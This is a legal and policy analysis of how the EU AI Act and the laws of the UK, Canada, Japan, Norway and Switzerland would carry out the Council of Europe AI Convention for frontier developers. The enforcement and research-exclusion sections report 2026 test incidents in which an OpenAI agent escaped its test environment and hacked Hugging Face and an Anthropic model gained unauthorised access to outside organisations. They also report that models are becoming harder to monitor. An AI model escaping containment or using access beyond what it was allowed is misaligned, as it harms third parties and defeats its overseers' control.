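In practice, "exclusively" means the EU plans no separate law to carry out the treaty and does not expect its member states to write their own. A national parliament that wanted stricter duties for chatbot developers could not use the Convention to get around the Act, which sets uniform rules across the EU market on most of the subjects it covers.

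The word cannot be taken entirely literally, because EU law leaves most compensation claims to national courts. A person in Portugal who is harmed by an AI system will usually sue under Portuguese civil law, and the EU will need such remedies to satisfy Article 14 of the Convention.

The decision also does not limit the EU's obligations to the other Parties. Under the general law of treaties, a party cannot excuse a breach by citing its internal rules, so a gap in EU law would be no defence. The Council claims only that the Convention and the Act coincide "to a large extent", which is enough to give the EU exclusive competence.

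### Which developers and models the Act covers

The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, and Article 2(1)(a) expressly includes providers based outside the EU (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Selling Europeans subscriptions to a model counts as placing it on the market, and so does letting them download its weights, even for free. A Chinese developer that does either is therefore formally subject to the Act, even if it has no European office.

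A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could seriously harm health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the EU.

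Nvidia's H100 chip, which many developers used for training in 2023 and 2024, can sustain about 400 trillion calculations a second. A cluster of 10,000 of them would pass the higher threshold in about 29 days and the lower one in about seven hours. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed the higher threshold in 2023.

The higher threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model is less dangerous than its training compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. This flexibility is useful because training compute is an increasingly poor measure of ability. A model that spends longer on each question can solve much harder problems without more training. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, which can happen before training ends.

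### What the Act requires of frontier developers

| Article of the Act | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | All providers of general-purpose models | Keep technical documents for the regulator, inform businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| 54 | Providers based outside the EU | Appoint an authorised representative in the EU |
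| 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model from theft and attack |

Developers that release their models under free and open-source licences are exempt from some of the documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative, but only if the model poses no systemic risk. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

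Article 55 goes well beyond Article 16 of the Convention by requiring developers to test the model itself, whatever its intended use. The Act's preamble also lists the dangers that the Convention leaves out, including help with biological and chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of human control.

The authorised representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. If the developer breaks its duties under the Act, the representative must resign and tell the regulator why. A developer with a representative may still have no money in Europe to pay a fine. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have Irish subsidiaries, so the EU is more likely to collect from them than from a company that does business in Europe only through an app.

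### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 state their duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security covers models with systemic risk.

Developers that sign the safety chapter must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must write a safety framework, decide in advance which levels of risk they would accept, and send the regulator a report on each model before its release. They must also normally let independent evaluators test the model. After a serious incident, they must submit an initial report within two days for severe disruption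 of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

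Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. A signatory can point to the code as evidence that it complies, while Meta, which has not signed, has to show the regulator that its own methods are adequate. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the regulator expects non-signatories to meet the three chapters in some other way. His firm acts as a representative for developers, so he has seen the regulator's letters but also has an interest in companies taking them seriously. If he is right, the code is close to being a standard for non-signatories too.

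### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees these duties. For the first year it could only ask for co-operation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

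The Commission can also take a model off the European market. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about recent incidents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A recall works better against a hosted chatbot than against a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

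The incidents took place during testing in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said these covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

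OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the incidents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office asked for more information about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

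Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg article based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It already has rules for such a case in an implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August and covers access to models, independent experts and a developer's right to respond before a fine. *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reproduces the regulation.

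The AI Office is small for this work. It has 140 staff members, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups also complained to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on what developers themselves declare, such as how much computing power they used.

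The AI Office's four months of letters are a modest record, and it had announced no fine by early December. But it has obtained answers from two American developers about events in their own test environments. The Convention would give a host state no new power to demand such answers.

### What the digital omnibus changed

The EU was amending the Act while the AI Office prepared to use its powers. The "digital omnibus" on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, became law on 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It is part of a larger package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital rules.

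The omnibus mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The omnibus also added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without a person's consent.

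The Digital Omnibus did not relax frontier developers' duties for general-purpose models, but it made their supervision more centralised. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). OpenAI therefore answers to the AI Office for both its models and ChatGPT, while a bank that builds a loan adviser on an OpenAI model still answers to a national authority.

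National authorities have been slow to prepare. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025 (European Parliament briefing, cited in 高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). People harmed by an ordinary business's use of a frontier model will depend mostly on national authorities.

### The Act's own exclusions

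The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Unlike the Convention, it therefore fully covers a system that serves both an army and a tax office. Because national security is a matter for each member state, the Council of the EU has told the Commission not to discuss or take positions on AI for national security at the Conference of the Parties.

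The research exclusion matters more to frontier developers. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing "in real-world conditions". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and lawyers have argued that it does not.

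The exception for real-world testing fits these incidents poorly, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and these agents were not meant to leave the laboratory. Article 55 is a more promising option for the Commission. It requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. This argument is reasonable if the developer sells the model or later does so, but much weaker if the model never reaches the market, because the provider's duties may then never begin.

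The Convention's exception for risky tests is broader than the Act's, so the treaty could cover a test in which an agent breaks into other companies' computers even if the Act does not. The EU would then need other law to address the risk, and hacking laws fit poorly because they generally punish people who act intentionally.

The Act's preamble is clearer than the Convention about models that stay inside a company. A developer has no duties for its own model if it uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Using an unreleased model to rank job applicants would therefore not be exempt. Using it to help build the next commercial model might not be exempt either, though a developer could argue that such work is research.

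### Matching the treaty to EU law

The table pairs the Convention's main duties with the closest EU rules. Article numbers in the middle column refer to the AI Act.

| Convention | Closest EU rules | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Article 8: transparency, oversight, AI-generated content | Articles 50 and 53, AI Office supervision | The public receives little beyond a summary of training data and labels on AI content |
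| Article 9: accountability | Fines, product liability law, national civil law | No general EU right to compensation for harm from AI |
| Article 10: equality | Anti-discrimination directives, data rules for high-risk systems | Outside employment, EU law does not prohibit every kind of discrimination |
| Article 11: privacy | GDPR | Small, unless the EU loosens the GDPR |
| Article 12: reliability | Articles 15 and 55 | Few duties for models without systemic risk outside high-risk uses |
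| Article 14: remedies | Articles 85 and 86, GDPR | The Act's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems |
| Article 15(2): notice that one is dealing with a machine | Article 50 | None of importance |
| Article 16: risk management | Articles 9, 27 and 55 | Uses outside the high-risk list, and some tests before release |
| Article 16(4): considering bans | Article 5, a list of banned practices | None of importance |

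EU law is much more specific than the treaty on several points. For example, Article 50 of the Act requires providers to add a machine-readable mark to AI-generated content, including text, while Article 8 of the Convention does not specify who must label such content. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add the mark.

The most important gap concerns people whom an AI system has treated unfairly. A letting agency in Lisbon might use a frontier model to rank applicants for a flat and reject the woman ranked last. Article 86 gives her no right to an explanation, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and hiring but not private renting. She can complain to an authority under Article 85, but only about a breach of the Act, and there may not have been one.

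The GDPR helps the rejected tenant more. It gives people rights over decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them, including the right to human review. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, she could demand meaningful information about the ranking if the agent simply followed it.

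She would probably lose these rights if the agent read every application and treated the ranking as one factor among several. Yet the ranking might have "substantially informed" the decision, which is the test in Article 14 of the Convention. The EU could reply that its high-risk list reflects its judgement about which systems significantly affect human rights, and that the Convention gives Parties some latitude in making that judgement. This defence is reasonable, but less convincing because the list omits housing.

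EU rules on compensation have even more gaps. A new directive on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or the loss of a flat. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases about AI, but abandoned it in 2025. The tenant could rely on EU law if the ranking marked her down for her ethnic origin, because EU law bans racial discrimination in housing, but she would have to rely on Portuguese law if it marked her down for her religion.

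These protections could also shrink, because the Commission's simplification package would amend the GDPR, including its rule on automated decisions. Those amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### What ratification adds

The AI Act binds frontier developers whether or not the EU joins the Convention, so ratification gave them no new duties. But ratification could influence how judges interpret the Act and how far politicians can weaken it.

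Once the Convention is in force for the EU, it will rank above ordinary EU legislation but below the EU's founding treaties. Courts must then interpret the AI Act consistently with it as far as the wording allows. The UN convention on disability, which the EU ratified in 2010, has already changed how the Court of Justice interprets EU legislation. In 2006 the Court had defined disability narrowly under an anti-discrimination directive. In *HK Danmark* (2013), the Court relied on the UN convention to adopt a broader definition, which could include long-term illness.

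A court could use the AI Convention in the same way to decide how far the Act's research exclusion extends. If the Act can reasonably be read as covering an agent that hacks outsiders during a test, the treaty's exception for risky testing is a reason to choose that reading. But a court could not use the treaty to override a clear exemption, and until the treaty enters into force, a court has less reason to consult it.

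Some supporters hope that ratification will also protect the Act from deregulation. A treaty obligation is harder to abandon than a domestic policy, since a breach wrongs other countries. Repealing the Act without a replacement would break the EU's promise to apply Chapters II to VI, and the other Parties could object.

The courts would probably not enforce that promise by striking down a weaker law. The Court of Justice tests EU legislation against a treaty only if the treaty's provisions are unconditional and sufficiently precise. In *Z.* (2014), it held that the UN disability convention did not meet this standard. The AI Convention is at least as open-ended, since it uses the phrase "as appropriate" and lets parties choose their measures.

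The Convention also requires far less than the Act does. The EU could stop requiring summaries of training data, halve the maximum fine or raise the threshold for systemic risk tenfold without breaching the Convention. It could probably also replace Article 55 of the Act with an effective industry code. But it could not abolish every route for complaints or every measure on AI-generated content while its current declaration stands.

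That declaration is easy to change because the Convention lets a Party replace it at any time. Within the EU, the Council would presumably have to approve a new one, and the governments that had just voted to weaken the Act would probably have the votes. A switch to "other appropriate measures" would attract criticism, particularly since the EU pushed for full coverage of companies during the negotiations. But that criticism would do little to deter governments that had already accepted the political backlash from deregulating.

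The omnibus is some evidence of how much the commitment restrains the EU, since Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules less than two months after ratifying the Convention. They did not breach it, because it was not in force. But if it entered into force on 1 May 2027, the EU would for seven months have to apply Chapters II to VI through an Act whose main protections for job applicants and borrowers did not yet apply. Until they did, it would have to rely on the GDPR and anti-discrimination law.

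Ratification may be more useful in trade negotiations. When American officials press the EU to exempt their companies from its AI rules, the Commission could answer that the EU has promised other countries it will address the risks from all private developers. That would be a sound reason to refuse a complete exemption, but not to refuse lower fines, later deadlines or a higher threshold, since the Convention allows all three.

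## What the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and other signatories would apply

The EU can show the other Parties the AI Act, a statute with detailed rules for frontier developers. The United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have no comparable statute. The Dutch Treaty Database lists no declaration from any of them on how they will apply the convention to private actors, so each can still choose "other appropriate measures" when it ratifies. They could point to a mixture of older laws and voluntary arrangements with developers. Norway plans to adopt the AI Act's rules, and Switzerland is drafting a law partly so that it can ratify.

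### The United Kingdom has set no date

The British government could easily ratify the treaty. Ministers would lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days and could then ratify it if neither House objected, so the delay since September 2024 is a matter of policy.

Parliamentarians asked about ratification at least three times in 2026 and never got a date. In an early February debate reproduced by Westminster Brief (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked when it would happen, and a minister replied by listing the international bodies in which Britain is active. Later that month Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he saw "no significant obstacles" to putting the Convention into effect, but called the work involved "pretty extensive" (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, uncorrected transcript, 2026). He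 said it was "still an open question" whether the Convention would extend to companies that do not act for public bodies.

Clement-Jones tried again in a Lords debate on 23 June, reminding the government of its earlier statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" once the UK ratified. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, answered that the Convention was flexible, created no new human rights obligations and gave states broad discretion, including over "sector-led regulation". Her answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier promise, because if sector-led regulation already satisfies the treaty, ratification gives the government little reason to enhance existing laws and measures.

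### What British law requires of a foreign developer

The UK has no AI statute. Existing regulators deal with most AI systems "at the point of use", as Lord Wood of Anfield put it in a written answer of 28 September 2026. At least 13 regulators have remits that involve AI, according to Computer Weekly, but none is dedicated to it.

A California company that sells chatbot subscriptions in Britain must still obey several general laws. Data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the live web or let users share content with one another. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue and ask a court to block a service. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human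 Rights that some chatbots fell outside the Act and that the government was seeking powers to bring them in. He also described a specific criminal liability for developers whose models can create child sexual abuse material.

None of these laws requires the company to test a new model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework or report a model's escape from a test environment. When Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked which regulators could stop a risky system before release, Narayan named only the conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. That Act loosened earlier restrictions on such decisions. He said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release.

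Chakrabarti also pointed out that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities. Someone treated unfairly by a private company's model has to rely on equality, data protection or consumer law, and a claim under equality law will usually be against the employer or bank that used the model. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the report that followed these hearings, the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised developers' freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful.

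In autumn 2026 Narayan suggested that copyright law already served much of the purpose of a frontier AI law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that developing a frontier language model in the UK was illegal, and that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence anyway. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that calling such development illegal was an overstatement. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that uses other material risks a civil claim by the copyright owner but is unlikely to commit a crime.

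The argument is even weaker for foreign developers, because they mostly train their models outside the UK. Getty Images had to abandon its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator after accepting there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright law also has no bearing on whether a model is dangerous, since a developer could license all its training data and still build a model that helps an attacker.

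The EU has proposed applying the AI Act "to a limited extent" in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, a post-Brexit agreement. The British government was assessing the proposal when Narayan answered a written question in March 2026. It would need agreement in the joint UK–EU committee and would be subject to further procedures under the Northern Ireland Act. A developer that already complies with the AI Act in the EU would have little extra to do in Northern Ireland.

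### Testing by agreement

The UK's most distinctive measure is the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that examines frontier models, often before their release. In early February 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute had run more than 30 tests in the previous couple of months. According to Westminster Brief, the tests use "clear red lines", such as a model's ability to copy itself or to deceive.

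Developers take part by choice. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praised the institute but stressed that it is not a regulator. Voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access to a model before release or disclosure of incidents. It also does not let the government insist on its own assessment of a model when that is less favourable than the company's. Companies can also control what outsiders learn. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript of the prime minister's evidence to MPs, that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on its use of AI to keep AI safe.

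Even so, testing of this kind could well count as an "appropriate measure". The commentary on Article 3 allows for voluntary measures, and the testing involves leading developers and covers dangers not mentioned in the treaty. The institute concentrates on security and loss of control and does much less work on discrimination or privacy, so the government would have to rely on its other regulators for those.

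The UK's reliance on the institute's tests is weak because a company can stop co-operating, while the duty to address risks continues as long as a state is a Party. If a major developer refused to share its next model, the UK could no longer cite the tests as its answer to the risks from that model and would need another measure, possibly a statutory one. Ratification would therefore give the government a reason to keep legislation in reserve.

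### International principles before a bill

Two UK parliamentary committees have called for stronger AI regulation. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety rules and proposed a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The government published its reply to the first report on 20 November and emphasised the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

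Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham took a different tone but kept the same order of events. He told MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to control them. He proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of major economies will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is used for good. Byrne records that Burnham also told MPs the independent experts might work inside the laboratories.

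When asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter reports that the government has no timetable for a bill, though Burnham accepted that safeguards might have to begin before the G20 summit in November 2027.

The Compact would address frontier developers much more directly than the Convention does. It would cover incident reports and independent checks, which the Convention does not make compulsory. The G20 also includes both the United States and China. But the Compact does not exist yet, and Burnham has not proposed making it a binding treaty. The UK has signed the Convention, which would be binding, but has left it unratified for more than two years. The UK could pursue both, since the Convention does not prevent its Parties from agreeing stricter rules elsewhere.

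### Canada after the AI and Data Act

Canada nearly enacted a statute that would have fitted the Convention well. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems. Amendments proposed in 2023 would have added separate duties for general-purpose systems. A minister could have ordered a company to stop offering a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm, and the highest fines would have been C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

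Critics objected that the government had consulted too little before introducing the bill and had left the most important definitions to later regulations. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. The Council of Europe announced that Canada and Japan both signed the Convention on 11 February, at an event linked to the AI Action Summit in Paris.

No comparable statute appears to have taken the bill's place. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said soon afterwards that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on adoption. Nor does the government appear to have set a date for ratifying the Convention. The measures it could describe to the other Parties are older or softer:

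- a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI, from September 2023
- the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 and does research but has no regulatory powers
- federal and provincial laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination.

Canada's voluntary code asks companies to assess risks, test their systems and label the output. Cohere, a developer in Toronto, signed it, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not among the early signatories, so it does almost nothing about the risks from foreign frontier developers. Canada would do better to cite its privacy laws, although under the federal one, from 2000, the privacy commissioner cannot fine a company and has to go to court for a binding order. Quebec's law is much stricter, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A company that uses personal information to make a fully automated decision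 about someone in the province must tell them and, on request, explain the reasons.

Canada is also the signatory for which the Convention's federal clause matters most. In a 1937 case about labour treaties, its highest court of appeal at the time held that signing a treaty does not give the federal Parliament power over provincial matters. Provinces control most private law, including compensation claims, and much of employment and consumer law. Canada has not made the reservation that the clause allows, but it could do so when it ratifies, and would then only have to recommend the parts of the treaty that fall under provincial control to the provinces. The clause would do little to justify having no rules on frontier models, because the federal government based the 2022 bill on its own power over international and interprovincial trade.

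Canada is better prepared to apply the Convention to its federal departments. A 2019 directive requires them to assess the impact of automated decision systems, tell people when they use them and offer a way to challenge the result. Much of this matches what Articles 14 to 16 of the Convention require of public authorities. The directive also affects foreign developers that supply those departments.

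### Japan's duty to co-operate

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the whole Act was in force by September. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025.

Article 7 of the Act obliges companies that develop or use AI in their business to co-operate with government measures. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and uses its findings to give companies guidance and advice. The Act contains no penalties, so a foreign developer that ignored the advice would break a legal duty without facing a fine.

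In October 2025, after users of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced many clips of well-known anime characters, a minister said the Japanese government had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. OpenAI has good reason to listen because it wants Japanese customers and partners. A developer that gave its model away and earned nothing in Japan would have much less reason to do so. Japan's data protection law gives the government more coercive powers. It also covers foreign companies that serve people in Japan, and a company that defies an order under it commits an offence.

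Japan does not appear to have announced a date for ratification. Its officials traditionally check that domestic law fully covers a treaty before the government ratifies it, so the Convention's flexible wording is particularly useful to them. If the treaty had required binding rules for companies, Japan would probably have had to rewrite a law it had just passed.

### The Hiroshima reports

Japan also led the Hiroshima AI Process during its G7 presidency in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, with 11 actions such as testing models before release, reporting incidents and protecting model weights. In February 2025 the OECD opened a scheme under which developers report publicly on how they follow the code. They answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects ranging from risk assessment to the marking of AI-generated content. About 20 organisations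 took part in the first round that April, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

There is a reasonable case that the scheme is an "appropriate measure". The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists the Hiroshima code among the texts the negotiators took into account, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom all endorsed the code as G7 members. Unlike Canada's domestic code, the scheme has attracted several leading frontier developers, and their answers are public.

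The OECD reporting scheme is a modest safeguard. Each company describes its own practices, and the OECD does not check whether the descriptions are true. A developer can report that it tests its models thoroughly without giving a single result. No Chinese developer took part in the first round, and a company that leaves the scheme loses only some goodwill. Article 3 requires a state to reduce the risks from these developers, and relying on the reports alone would do little to achieve that. The reports would be more useful in support of a stronger measure, for example by helping a regulator decide which companies to question.

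### Norway and Switzerland

Norway is the only one of these five countries that has promised to apply Chapters II to VI to private companies. In June 2025 its government opened a consultation on a draft act that would bring the EU's AI Act into Norwegian law almost unchanged. As a member of the European Economic Area (EEA), Norway adopts most EU single-market rules, but the AI Act must be added to the EEA Agreement before it binds companies there. The government originally aimed for the summer of 2026.

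The AI Act would largely solve the problem of Norway's small market. A developer that objected to rules unique to Norway could leave, but it would gain almost nothing by leaving to avoid duties it already has in the EU. It still needs to be settled who would supervise frontier developers for Norway. The Commission does this in the EU, but under the EEA Agreement the EFTA Surveillance Authority usually takes the Commission's place in dealing with companies. Until the Act takes effect in Norway, foreign developers there are mainly subject to the GDPR, which Norway already applies, and to consumer and discrimination law.

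Switzerland is outside the EEA and has decided against copying the AI Act. On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, announced that it would ratify the Convention and change Swiss law where necessary. It wants sector-specific rules where possible, and general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It planned to open a consultation on the draft law by the end of 2026 but now intends to open it in spring 2027. Parliament must then approve the treaty and the law, and opponents could demand a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. Ratification before 2028 therefore seems unlikely.

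For now, a foreign developer with Swiss customers mainly has to follow the data protection act of 2023. The Swiss data protection commissioner considers that the act applies directly to AI and entitles people to know when they are communicating with a machine. The commissioner can order a company to stop processing data but cannot fine it. Criminal fines of up to 250,000 francs apply mainly to the individuals responsible. Switzerland has not yet declared how it will treat private companies under the convention, and the new law may make this clearer than the declaration does.

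### Where the next ratifications might come from

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the three EEA members outside the EU, have signed the Convention, belong to the Council of Europe and are due to apply the AI Act. If all three ratified, they would supply the three ratifications by Council of Europe members that the Convention needs, and one more from any other signatory would bring it into force.

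Seven other signatories are candidates for EU membership: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. A candidate must adopt EU law before it joins, so the Convention would add little to what it already has to do. But Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in its declaration, so candidacy does not guarantee that a state will apply Chapters II to VI to companies. None of these ten states had ratified the Convention by 23 October 2026, and none seems to have set a date for ratification.

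If these states ratify first, the Convention will enter into force mainly among countries that have adopted the AI Act or expect to. It would then add little for frontier developers, who already have to meet the Act's stricter requirements in the EU. Ratification by the UK, Canada or Japan would be a better test of the treaty, because the AI Act is not law in those countries.

### The five compared

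The table shows the powers each country has over a foreign frontier developer. For Norway, it includes powers that will follow from the AI Act.

| | Binding rule on general-purpose models | Access to unreleased models | Power to fine | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | None | By agreement, through the AI Security Institute | Under data protection and online safety law, but not for skipping safety tests | A court can block a service under online safety law, but no one can halt a model's release because it is dangerous |
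| **Canada** | None | By agreement only | Mainly under Quebec's privacy law | Some provincial privacy commissioners can order a company to stop using data |
| **Japan** | Only a duty to co-operate, without penalties | By agreement only | Not under the AI Promotion Act, but for defying an order under data protection law | Orders to stop misusing personal data |
| **Norway** | The AI Act's rules, once they take effect there | Doubtful, because the AI Act's duties depend largely on a model reaching the market | Under the GDPR now, and under the AI Act later | Orders to stop processing data now, and withdrawal of a model under the AI Act later |
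| **Switzerland** | None | None | Small fines, mainly on individuals | Orders to stop processing data |

Every country in the table can act against a developer that misuses personal data, so data protection authorities have usually been the first to challenge foreign AI companies. But privacy law is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because a model that can break into a power grid's computers may have been trained and sold in full compliance with it.

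The UK stands out for its expertise. Its AI Security Institute sometimes gets access to frontier models before their public release, which few regulators with stronger legal powers get. Norway, by contrast, will have binding rules but few specialists of its own, so it will depend on the EU's AI Office for most of its expertise.

### Would ratification oblige any of them to change its law?

The UK, Canada and Japan could probably ratify the convention without passing a new law on private companies. The Council of Europe's commentary allows a state to keep, clarify, better enforce or even simplify its existing regulation. Each country has laws on privacy and discrimination, and each could also point to guidance, a safety institute and the Hiroshima reports. Canada would have the weakest case on frontier models, since most of the developers concerned did not join its code at the start.

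This freedom extends only to the means. The drafters' commentary on Article 4 describes states' human rights duties as obligations "of result", and Article 3 preserves those duties whichever option a state chooses for companies. If a chatbot caused people in Canada serious and repeated harm, and neither the code nor any existing law addressed it, Canada could not cite the code as a defence.

The whole Convention applies to public bodies' use of AI, including the provisions on information and remedies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them, and that gaps in the law leave some of them without redress. If that is right, the UK needs to make changes before it can comply. It could make many of them through instructions to departments, without an Act of Parliament. The changes would affect foreign developers mainly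 through their government contracts.

Norway's position is stricter because it chose Chapters II to VI. Its existing law covers privacy and discrimination well but seems to lack the measure on AI-generated content that those chapters require. The AI Act would add one. Norway will therefore have to change its law, but it is doing so because of the EEA and would have done so without the Convention.

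Of the five, only Switzerland's government lawyers have publicly concluded that existing law covers just part of the treaty. Narayan was much less concerned about British law. Some of the difference is real, because the UK has a general Equality Act and Switzerland has no equivalent that covers private companies. But the Swiss lawyers also found gaps in transparency, impact assessment and oversight, and Narayan's evidence suggests similar gaps in the UK. A more likely explanation is that the Swiss government set out to find what the treaty might require, while British ministers have mostly described how few changes it would need.

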